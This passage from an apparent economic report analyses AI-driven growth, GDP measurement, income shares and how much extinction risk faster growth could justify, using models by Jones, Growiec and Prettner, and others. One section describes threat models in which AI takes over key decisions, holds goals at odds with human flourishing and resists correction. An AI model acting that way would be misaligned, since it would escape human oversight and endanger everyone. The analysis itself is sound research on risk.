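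Newer evidence for a singularity is mixed. The share of income going to computers has fallen, which counts against one. But capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti's data, which is consistent with one. At that pace, capital would not take all income until about 2170 (own arithmetic).

American productivity growth has picked up. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it at about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4%. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, at first found no sign of AI in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision of the data.

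These figures don't refute Acemoglu's forecast, which is for total factor productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in May that growth in this measure had been weak while output per hour rose strongly. Output per hour goes up when firms give workers more equipment, and AI companies have been spending heavily on it. Part of the acceleration also began before chatbots. In work that Bontadini and colleagues summarise, making and using software accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth and of its acceleration since 2017.

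Differences between industries should be more revealing than the national average. Syverson (2026) proposes checking whether productivity growth has risen more in the industries that use AI most (information, finance and professional services). Mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it least. If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, rapid progress in the industries that use AI most would make their services cheap, and a growing share of spending would go to the industries that use it least.

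This evidence cannot yet distinguish slow growth from an eventual explosion. AI Frontiers argues that it favours the sceptics so far, but notes that people who predict explosive growth are not making a claim about 2026. A few years of 2.7% growth would rule out Acemoglu's forecast only if AI caused it, and would be consistent with nearly every other forecast.

### Why real GDP becomes hard to interpret

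Economists compare output across years by valuing both years' goods at the same prices. Their choice of which year's prices to use makes little difference when relative prices hardly change, but it can make a tenfold difference when one price falls by 99%.

In a hypothetical economy, people spend 100 on legal documents and 900 on nursing care. AI then cuts the price of a document from 10 to 0.10, and people buy 1,000 documents instead of 10. The amount and price of care stay the same. All figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

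| Method | Growth in output |
|---|---|
| Old prices | ×10.9 |
| New prices | ×1.11 |
| Geometric mean of the two | ×3.5 |
| Gain to consumers, if ε = 1 at every price | ×1.58 |

As in the gold example in the first section, old prices make the gain look far too large and new prices make it look too small. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two results and link many short periods. If the price fell gradually, with people always spending a tenth of their income on documents, the linked index would correctly show a gain of about 58%. If it fell within a single period, the index would show output growing to 3.5 times its old level, a gain more than four times as large for the same improvement in living standards.

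Statisticians make the opposite error if they miss the fall in price. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a simple will that costs $150 from a lawyer and $0.50 from an AI. If people still make the same number of wills but the price index records no change, the output of wills seems to fall by 99.7% (own arithmetic). According to the newsletter, the American price index for legal services mostly follows the cost of employing people and does not adjust for higher productivity. Bontadini and colleagues find that no official price index captures how quickly AI is becoming cheaper.

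A 30% growth rate in an economic model may therefore mean something different from a 30% growth rate in the national accounts. Forecasters should state which prices they use. Forecasting quantities that people care about, such as hours of nursing care per patient or the number of homes a builder can finish in a year, would be even more informative.

### Who gets the extra output

Even a correctly measured rise in output doesn't show who gains. Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and workers received 60% of it before the rise. If they keep that share, their income also grows tenfold, from 60 to 600. If their share falls to 1%, their income drops by 83%, to 10. Their income stays at 60 if their share falls to 6% (own arithmetic).

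Weak links can protect workers because, as long as some essential tasks need people, very productive machines make those people's time more valuable. When farm machines replaced most farm workers, for example, food became cheap and people moved to work that machines could not do. According to AI Frontiers, farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold and labour still receives around two thirds of national income.

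The danger is greater when AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. The workers lose their jobs, prices hardly fall, and much of their former pay goes to the owners of the machines. In the extreme case, AI could take over a large part of the $60 trillion wage bill and add almost nothing to output. In a working paper described by ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron predict about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run, falling prices, and 20 million lost American jobs.

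With full automation, no human task would be scarce, and almost all income would go to the owners of capital. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that most people would still be well off. The company calls a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate and points out that most families own some assets, such as a house or a retirement fund. It says that if tax revenue grew in proportion to GDP, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

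That is a large condition because Social Security gets most of its money from taxes on wages. Its funding would shrink along with labour's share of income unless Congress began to tax capital instead, and people with no assets would depend entirely on that decision.

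## How much risk AI-driven growth could justify

Suppose that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Comparing the dollar value of the extra output with that of the lives at risk can be a misleading way to decide how much risk to accept. If American output grew by 10% a year for 40 years instead of 2%, the extra output would total about 425 times current yearly GDP, or $13 quadrillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. By this reckoning, the country should deploy AI as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 80% (own arithmetic).

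Few people would accept that gamble. The calculation treats each dollar of extra output as worth the same as a dollar today, although most of the extra dollars would go to people already many times richer than we are. It also values lives at what people pay for safety now. As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so economists have to compare the gains and the risk in utility.

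### Income and survival in the same units

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes that comparison. The figures below come from this working paper, which a journal later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He sets the utility of being dead at zero. A year of life in which a person consumes *c* times today's average then has a utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − θ) ÷ (1 − θ), or ū + ln c if θ = 1

The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all. Jones sets it using a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Today's utility is therefore 6, whatever the curvature of the utility function. The other figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

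| Consumption compared with today | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Ten times as much | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

When θ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility above ū. At θ = 2, becoming ten times as rich raises utility from 6 to 6.9, and becoming infinitely rich adds only another 0.1. Dying lowers utility by at least 6. If people could choose only between today's living standards forever and a gamble on infinite wealth, they should therefore accept a risk of death of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14% (own arithmetic).

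The value of life also rises much faster with income when curvature is high. At θ = 2, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, but for people ten times as rich it is worth 69 times their own annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, the figure for the richer group would be only 8.3 times (own arithmetic). Jones points out that people in poor countries would be more willing to gamble on growth than people in rich ones, because they have more to gain from extra consumption.

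### How long to run a dangerous machine

In Jones's simplest model, people decide how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the gain from 10% growth.

With logarithmic utility, life becomes that valuable only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold. The chance of extinction by then is one in three. At θ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. At θ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years.

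If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. The growth is worth the risk only while a year of life is worth less than five times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six times. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% shortens the best running time from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the important result is how sharply the best running time changes with the risk.

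### The cut-off risk

In a second model, which does not require an estimate of the yearly risk, AI either kills everyone at once, with probability δ, or raises growth forever. Jones looks for the cut-off value of δ, at which people would be indifferent between deploying AI and never deploying it.

He assumes 2% growth without AI. He discounts future utility by 2% a year, half of it because 1% of people die each year. For θ above 1, total welfare per person is then

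U = ū ÷ 2% − 1 ÷ [(θ − 1) × (2% + (θ − 1) × growth)]

At θ = 2, ū is 7 and the first term is 350. With 2% growth the second term is 25, so welfare without AI is 325. With 10% growth the second term shrinks to 8.3, so welfare is 341.7 if people survive. Deploying AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so δ must be below 4.9%.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite growth and half the mortality |
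|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At θ = 2, welfare cannot exceed 350, so even infinite growth would justify a risk of only 7.1%. This is half of the 14% calculated above because ordinary growth would also make people much richer in time, and only the additional gain counts as a benefit of AI. With logarithmic utility, welfare has no upper limit, so infinite growth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that most economists use utility functions with higher curvature.

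In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), he said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true at θ = 2 or 3, where 10% growth justifies about 70% as much risk as infinite growth does, but not with logarithmic utility.

### Longer lives

Lower mortality raises the cut-off far more than faster growth does. If AI also halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cut-off at θ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both change the chance of being alive, so the benefit of lower mortality doesn't shrink as people get richer.

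Longer lives without faster growth would justify a risk of about 26%. Even a 10% cut in mortality would roughly double the cut-off for 10% growth, to 9.7% (own arithmetic). If curvature is 2 or more, the best argument for accepting a large risk is therefore medical. It holds only if AI lowers mortality and people could not get the same treatments without the dangerous system. If safer technology would achieve half the improvement anyway, the cut-off falls from 29% to about 18% (own arithmetic).

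Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off. Jones lowers the part of the discount rate that doesn't come from mortality from 1% to −0.45%. At θ = 2 with infinite growth, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%. Part of that increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, a doubled lifespan and no discounting, Jones gets a cut-off of 50%.

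### Takeover and delayed extinction

Jones treats the danger as a single event when AI arrives. *The Economics of p(doom)* also covers extinction that comes later. Growiec and Prettner split the probability of doom into four parts: the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that it is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals if they turn out to be wrong later (p₄). Then

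p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are one half, the result is 19%. Quite different beliefs can give the same result, such as that a takeover is unlikely, or that it is likely but mostly harmless.

They describe several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI might not care about people at all, or it might supply most of what they need but omit something essential, such as fresh water. It might produce something useful to itself but deadly to people. It might cause damage that builds up as the economy grows, or stop working after people have come to depend on it.

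In their model, growth can explode only after a takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise limit it. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk. The table shows how much risk their planner accepts if a takeover raises growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3%. The last column is this report's own calculation and uses Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

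| θ | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 379 years | 7.8% |

The two middle columns are closely linked. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it is about as bad as a 0.28% risk of losing everything now.

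The second and last columns differ because the models use different values of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum reproduces their results. This ratio appears to come from average consumption of about $47,000 a year and a minimum of $1 a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 times a year's consumption at θ = 1, 430 times at θ = 1.5 and 47,000 times at θ = 2. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would be about 9% instead of 0.28% (own arithmetic). Growiec and Prettner vary growth, curvature and discounting widely but keep the minimum fixed, so their conclusion that AI must be "almost" completely safe is much less robust than their tables suggest.

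Whether patience raises or lowers the acceptable risk also depends on the curvature of utility, θ. At θ = 1 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34% to 88%. At θ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility is unbounded at θ = 1, so a patient planner keeps gaining from faster growth forever. At θ = 1.5, utility has a ceiling that people would eventually approach with ordinary growth anyway, and a patient planner places more value on the future that could be lost.

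### What people would pay for safe AI

If nobody can stop AI development, the planner may still be able to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of yearly consumption the planner would give up as 1 − EV. EV, the equivalent variation, is the fraction of consumption with perfectly safe AI that would leave people no better off than in the risky world.

For an immediate 10% risk of extinction at θ = 1, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, EV is 0.125, so people would give up 87.5%. Across all the growth and discount rates they try, people would give up roughly 70% or more. For this case, their definition leads to

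share given up = 1 − exp[−risk × (value of a year of life + growth ÷ discount rate)]

With the numbers above, the exponent is −10% × (10.8 + 10), or about −2.1. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption rather than 10.8 times, the share is still 80% (own arithmetic). At θ = 1, the result therefore doesn't depend much on the initial value of a year of life, which matters much more at higher curvature.

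However, the 87.5% is a share of consumption in a world that grows by 30% a year. People would start with an eighth of today's living standard, return to today's level in about seven years (own arithmetic), and then become far richer. Giving up the same share of income in an economy growing at 2% would be a much larger sacrifice, so the 87.5% is not directly comparable to a safety budget measured as a share of today's GDP.

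Growiec and Prettner also leave out the chance of an AI takeover when they claim that people would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at the probability of doom given by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, which is below 0.01%. Their calculation uses a 1% chance of misalignment and a 1% chance that AI is not corrigible, both of which apply only after a takeover. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over is 0.5%. Including it lowers the willingness to pay from about 25% of consumption to 0.14%, at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate (own arithmetic).

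When θ is above 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner either prefers not to build transformative AI or would give up almost all consumption to make it safe. But they doubt that such a planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and company heads may decide for everyone, and Growiec and Prettner think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk.

### When standing still is dangerous

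All these calculations assume that the world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce the risk by bringing solutions sooner and making people rich enough to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises total risk is then usually positive and may be high. Up to that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival.

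The December 2024 version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, explains the argument in detail. It distinguishes state risk, which depends on what technology people have, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Nuclear arsenals create a state risk because they are dangerous every year they exist, while a one-time experiment that might go wrong creates a transition risk.

Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.5% a year until its technology is ten times as advanced as it is now, and is safe after that. At 2% growth, reaching that level takes 115 years, with a 44% chance of a catastrophe on the way. At 10% growth, it takes 23 years, with an 11% chance (own arithmetic). If technology stopped advancing, the risk would stay at 0.5% a year and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. If no level of technology is safe, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any growth rate,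 so growth doesn't make it more likely.

Speed does much less to reduce transition risk. Ten experiments with a 1% risk each have a 9.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether people run them in one decade or in ten (own arithmetic), and stopping early avoids the risk from the remaining experiments. The one-time danger in Jones's model is a transition risk. According to a passage from the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), rushing can make transitions so much more dangerous that growth should not exceed a certain rate. But the safest growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

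But why should the world ever become safe? Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their answer on the same curvature that makes people in Jones's model so cautious. In their model, people can use a share *x* of what technology makes possible for consumption and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

technology^α × x^β, where β is greater than α

Better technology raises risk if people's behaviour doesn't change. But if α is 1 and β is 2, a society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption the same halves its risk (own arithmetic). If people value extra consumption less as they get richer, they will increasingly make that choice. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that such a shift towards safety fits the data and cites the sharp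 rise in research spending on alternative energy.

The shift is not guaranteed. In an early version of the paper, Aschenbrenner found that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly. In an example from the 2024 version, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while other technology speeds up, and acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. The argument for speed applies to progress in all fields together, so it doesn't show that a laboratory should develop more capable AI faster while its safety research stays the same.

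A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that speeding up growth may be a bad idea if the risk is still low but about to rise to a high peak. In the model, going faster helps even then, if the world will cross the peak anyway. The objection is stronger if people could stay at the current low risk for a long time. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, a catastrophe is certain in the long run but would take 10,000 years on average, so someone who discounts the future by 2% a year would give it little weight.

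How much AI risk is worth taking therefore depends heavily on the size of the existing risk. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity would survive a few hundred thousand years or more if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of 10 to 100. They expect unsafe AI to shorten it to decades. If they are right, the risk humanity faces without AI is too small to justify taking much risk from AI.

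Jones's formula can include the existing risk, because extinction risk enters it the same way mortality does. The table starts from his cut-off of 4.9% for 10% growth at θ = 2 and changes one assumption at a time (own arithmetic).

| Changed assumption | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| AI ends an existing extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | 5.4% |
| AI ends an existing extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | 9.6% |
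| Growth with AI is 30% | 6.3% |
| Growth without AI is zero | 12.2% |
| A year of life is worth 3 times a year's consumption | 8.7% |
| A year of life is worth 12 times a year's consumption | 2.6% |

Ending an existing risk of 1 in 1,000 a year matters more than tripling the growth rate. But this assumes that AI removes the risk completely and at once. AI could also make the risk worse, for example by helping people design pathogens.

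### Growth without AI, and waiting

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's simplest model, in which the economy stops growing as soon as people switch the AI off. The post instead assumes 2% growth after the switch-off. People then give up less by switching the AI off, so they should run it for less time. With almost logarithmic utility, the optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case they should no longer run it at all.

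The post also considers a six-month pause for safety research before deployment. AI would bring 30% growth, and the pause would lower its yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either people discount the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. One reason is that with higher curvature people would run the AI for only a few years, so a small cut in the yearly risk prevents fewer deaths. When the pause helps, the gain is at most 3.27% of the value of the future, and when it doesn't, the loss is around 0.4%. A later section on the best length of a pause contained a coding error, and according to a correction from August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

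Jones notes that it may be better to wait until AI is safer. His cut-off compares deploying AI now with never deploying it, so a risk below the cut-off doesn't show that people should deploy it now. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and has a 1% chance of killing everyone if people deploy it now. The table shows how much safer it must become to justify a one-year delay, calculated from his model (own arithmetic).

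| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.7 |
| θ = 2 | 0.18 |
| θ = 2, and AI halves mortality | 0.64 |

At θ = 2, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.8%, because the growth people would miss is worth little to them. If AI would also halve mortality, people it could have saved die during the delay, so the delay has to remove almost two thirds of the risk to be worthwhile.

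## Adding values across risks, people and generations

Most of the estimates so far treat advanced AI as the only danger that people might pay to avoid. A government also has to consider pandemics and wars, and what safety is worth to millions of people, some of them not yet born. Adding these values together can give the wrong total, even if each one is correct.

### Several catastrophes and one budget

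*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) begins with a simple case in which two catastrophes, such as a flood and a plague, will each halve consumption at a known future date unless people prevent them. Consumption is 1 today. At the later date it will be 1 if people prevent both, ½ if they prevent one and ¼ if they prevent neither. With curvature (θ) of 2, the utility of consuming *c* is −1/*c*. Without discounting, total welfare is −5 if people do nothing (−1 today and −4 later). Free prevention would raise welfare to −3 if people prevented one catastrophe and −2 if they prevented both.

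Giving up a fraction *w* of consumption at both dates divides these numbers by 1 − *w*. People would therefore pay up to 40% of their consumption to prevent only the flood or only the plague, because −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5. They would pay up to 60% to prevent both, because −2 ÷ 0.4 = −5. Adding the two separate values gives 80%, which overstates what preventing both is worth to them.

Now suppose that preventing either one costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth 40%, so each passes a cost-benefit test by itself.

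| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5 |
| One | −3 ÷ 0.65 = −4.62 |
| Both | −2 ÷ 0.65² = −4.73 |

People should prevent exactly one disaster, and it doesn't matter which. After they give up the 40% that preventing the flood is worth, preventing the plague is worth only a third of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs.

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random and can happen repeatedly. The willingness to pay (WTP) to avert two kinds of catastrophe, *w*₁₂, then follows from the separate values *w*₁ and *w*₂:

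1 + (1 − *w*₁₂)^(1 − θ) = (1 − *w*₁)^(1 − θ) + (1 − *w*₂)^(1 − θ)

If θ is 3 and averting each catastrophe separately is worth 60% and 20%, averting both is worth 61.7%. Someone who has already paid 60% to avert the larger one would give up only about 4% of what is left to avert the smaller one.

To choose among many projects, Martin and Pindyck convert each WTP *w* into a benefit *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − θ) − 1 and each cost *τ* into *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − θ) − 1. The best set of projects has the highest score on

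(1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Benefits add up while costs multiply, so each further project needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to be worthwhile. In one of their examples, θ is 2, averting a large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, and averting either of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The scores for averting one small catastrophe, and for averting the large one and one small one together, are this report's own calculations.

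| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One small one | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one small one | 1.39 |
| Both small ones | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst danger first and then looked for the next best project would avert the large catastrophe and one of the small ones, then stop. It would miss the best combination, which does not include averting the large catastrophe.

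Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven dangers, which do not include AI: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them alone is worth more than it costs, but at θ = 2 society should avert all except climate change and earthquakes. At θ = 4 it should avert a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They stress that their inputs are rough.

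The sum of the separate values can be too high or too low, depending on how an analyst calculates them. In *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) also give the value of averting each danger as if the other six did not exist. We calculated the sums in the table ourselves.

| | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of seven values, each allowing for the other dangers | 46% | 91% |
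| Sum of seven values, each ignoring the other dangers | 34% | 30% |
| WTP to avert all seven together | 34% | 44% |

The other dangers make people poorer on average in the future, when a further loss would hurt more, so averting any one danger is worth more. At θ = 4, averting the virus is worth 31% of consumption, but only 14.5% if the other dangers are ignored. Studies that look at one danger at a time can therefore undervalue protection against it, even though adding up the correct separate values overstates the value of averting all the dangers together.

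The same applies to parts of a single risk. If removing a whole risk is worth 40% of consumption and θ is 2, halving it is worth 25% (own arithmetic). Two teams that each value their own half of the work at 25% will together claim 50%, although removing the whole risk is worth only 40%.

This matters only when the sums are large compared with the economy, though many small projects can together reach that size. If many projects are each worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should carry out 17 of them at θ = 2 but only six at θ = 4. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), people can judge each project separately, whatever its size. The $1.8 billion that donors may give to AI safety in 2026 is about 0.006% of American GDP (own arithmetic), so it hardly affects what people can afford to spend on other dangers. A budget of 15.8% of GDP, the baseline in Jones's model, would affect that spending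 much more.

### Saved from one danger, exposed to the next

Someone who survives one danger can still die from another. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next century, nuclear war a 5% chance and an engineered pandemic a 3% chance, and that the three risks are independent. Removing the AI risk then raises the chance of survival by 9.2 percentage points, not 10, because war or a pandemic would sometimes kill the people whom AI would have killed. The gains from removing each risk while the other two remain add up to 16.1 points, but removing all three together gains 17.1 (own arithmetic).

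The gap is much wider for larger risks. With two independent dangers of 50% each, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing both raises it to 100%. The measures are complements, so each is worth more if the other succeeds. This works against the budget effect, in which paying for one measure makes the next harder to afford. For large risks, an analyst has to calculate both effects.

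Leaving competing risks out of a model can change its estimates in unexpected ways. Martin and Pindyck's 2017 model combines nuclear terrorism, which lowers everyone's consumption, with a virus that kills 5% of the population on average. At θ = 2, people would pay 15.3% of their consumption to avert nuclear terrorism, 26.5% to avert the virus and 35.7% to avert both. Without the virus in the model, they would pay only 12.5% to avert nuclear terrorism. One would expect them to pay more, since terrorists could harm more people if no virus had reduced the population.

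The reason seems to be how the model represents death. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) treats dying as a fall in consumption, to an eighth of the normal level when θ is 2. In the model, a nuclear attack therefore lowers the imaginary consumption of people the virus has already killed, and preventing that accounts for almost half of the calculated benefit. If nothing can make the dead worse off, averting nuclear terrorism is worth 11.9%, slightly less than without the virus (own arithmetic).

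### A benefit that everyone shares

Economists call a lower risk of extinction a public good because it protects everyone at once, and protecting one more person costs nothing. Its value is therefore the sum of what all the people it protects would pay for it.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. The table shows what the project is worth to different decision-makers if they count only their own gain (own arithmetic).

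| Whose gain counts | Total at stake | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory that values its own survival at $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10,000 |
| A country of 25 million people, at $10 million a life | $250 trillion | $2.5 million |
| The United States, at $10 million a life | $3,300 trillion | $33 million |
| Everyone, with lives outside the United States at $1 million | $11,000 trillion | $110 million |

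In the 2026 Giblin Lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh argues that the project is worth its cost to the world but not to any country acting alone. If one country pays for AI safeguards or safer biological laboratories, all countries benefit, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay.

Free-riding can cut safety spending far below the best level, or even to zero. Suppose the first dollar of safety spending is worth $20 to the world and $2 to each of ten equal countries, and returns diminish along the exponential curve from the section on budgets. Acting together, the countries would spend 4.3 times as much as one of them would spend alone. If they act separately, no country gains by adding more once one has spent the smaller amount, so the world spends 23% of the best budget. If 25 equal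 countries share the benefit, the first dollar is worth only 80 cents to each, so none of them spends anything (own arithmetic).

Leigh argues that companies keep much of the profit from a more capable model, while most of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals, the public and future generations. Markets left alone will therefore produce too little safety. Governments also get little credit for preventing disasters, because it is hard to show voters what was prevented. Individual voters have little reason to study these risks, because they can hardly influence how the world responds.

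The argument is strong, but it concerns incentives and doesn't estimate what the next project is worth. If a dollar of safety spending does less than a dollar's worth of good worldwide, a government that ignores foreigners is right not to spend it, though for the wrong reason. Incentives are also stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. Companies have a strong incentive to fix faults that would put off buyers, as with the household robots mentioned earlier, but far less incentive to prevent a failure that would kill their competitors' customers along with their own.

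### Rich lives and poor lives

The $1 million value for a life outside the United States in the table above is a moral choice as well as an estimate. People with less money can pay less for safety, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is lower in poor countries. Pindyck and Martin cite estimates that the VSL rises by about 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. At 0.55%, people with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of about $2.8 million, compared with $10 million for Americans. If the VSL rose in proportion to income, theirs would be $1 million (own arithmetic).

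Adding up such values gives more weight to rich people's lives. At about $2.8 million each, saving 300 people in the poorer country is worth about $845 million, less than the $1 billion for saving 100 Americans (own arithmetic). Poorer people give up fewer dollars for the same benefit because each dollar is worth more to them, not because they value their lives less. If the beneficiaries pay for a project, their WTP shows whether it leaves them better off, but it is a bad guide for a donor deciding whom to save. Within a country, an agency can avoid the problem by using one value for everyone, as EPA does.

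Placing a higher value on rich people's lives than on poor people's changes the estimated total benefit of preventing human extinction, but not whose lives are saved, because preventing extinction saves everyone. The unequal values matter more when a government compares AI safety with protection from a disease found mainly in poor countries. The AI project will then look better partly because it also protects rich people.

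The same estimates are a problem for models of AI and growth. Pindyck and Martin note that a VSL rising by only 0.5% to 0.6% with each 1% of income is inconsistent with curvature above 1. In Jones's model with θ = 2, becoming ten times richer raises the dollar value people place on a year of life about 115-fold. At 0.55% per 1% of income, that value would rise only 3.5-fold (own arithmetic). If the 0.55% figure also holds for people far richer than anyone alive today, Jones's model greatly exaggerates how cautious growth would make them.

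### People not yet born

Suppose that a measure taken now will save everyone from extinction a century from now, when 8 billion people will be alive, and that each life is worth $1 million. The benefit will be $8,000 trillion when it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, its present value is

$8,000 trillion ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰ = $8,000 trillion ÷ 19.2 = $416 trillion

The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for a benefit that comes in 500 years (own arithmetic).

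| Discount rate | Benefit in 100 years | Benefit in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 trillion | $8,000 trillion |
| 1% | $2,960 trillion | $55 trillion |
| 3% | $416 trillion | $3 billion |
| 5% | $61 trillion | $200,000 |

At a 5% annual discount rate, saving 8 billion people in 500 years is worth less than saving one person now. Leigh applies the same arithmetic to the past and notes that a 5% rate makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of everyone alive today combined. He accepts rates of 3% to 5% for income and consumption but finds them hard to defend for lives.

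One reason to discount future income is that people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. But richer people would also pay more to stay alive. If incomes grow by 2% a year and the VSL grows with them, the benefit in 100 years has a present value of $441 trillion at a 5% discount rate, compared with $61 trillion if the VSL stays at today's level (own arithmetic). On these assumptions, using today's VSL undervalues future lives by a factor of about seven.

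The total also depends on whether people who do not yet exist count. Leigh draws on two positions from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, adding happy lives makes the world better, so extinction destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

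How much this choice matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose the population stays constant and 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, so they live 40 more years on average. The table shows the discounted years of life that extinction today would destroy, per person now alive (own arithmetic).

| Discount rate | Counting only people now alive | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 20 |
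| 3% | 18 | 33 |
| 1% | 29 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 1,000 |

Counting future people raises the loss by only half at a 5% discount rate, but 26-fold at 0.1%. With no discounting, counting only people alive today gives a loss of close to 40 years, so an astronomical total requires both counting future people and discounting little or not at all.

Preventing an AI catastrophe protects an enormous future only if people also remove nearly all the other extinction risks. Leigh cites an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. But if other causes still pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity will last another 1,000 years on average (own arithmetic).

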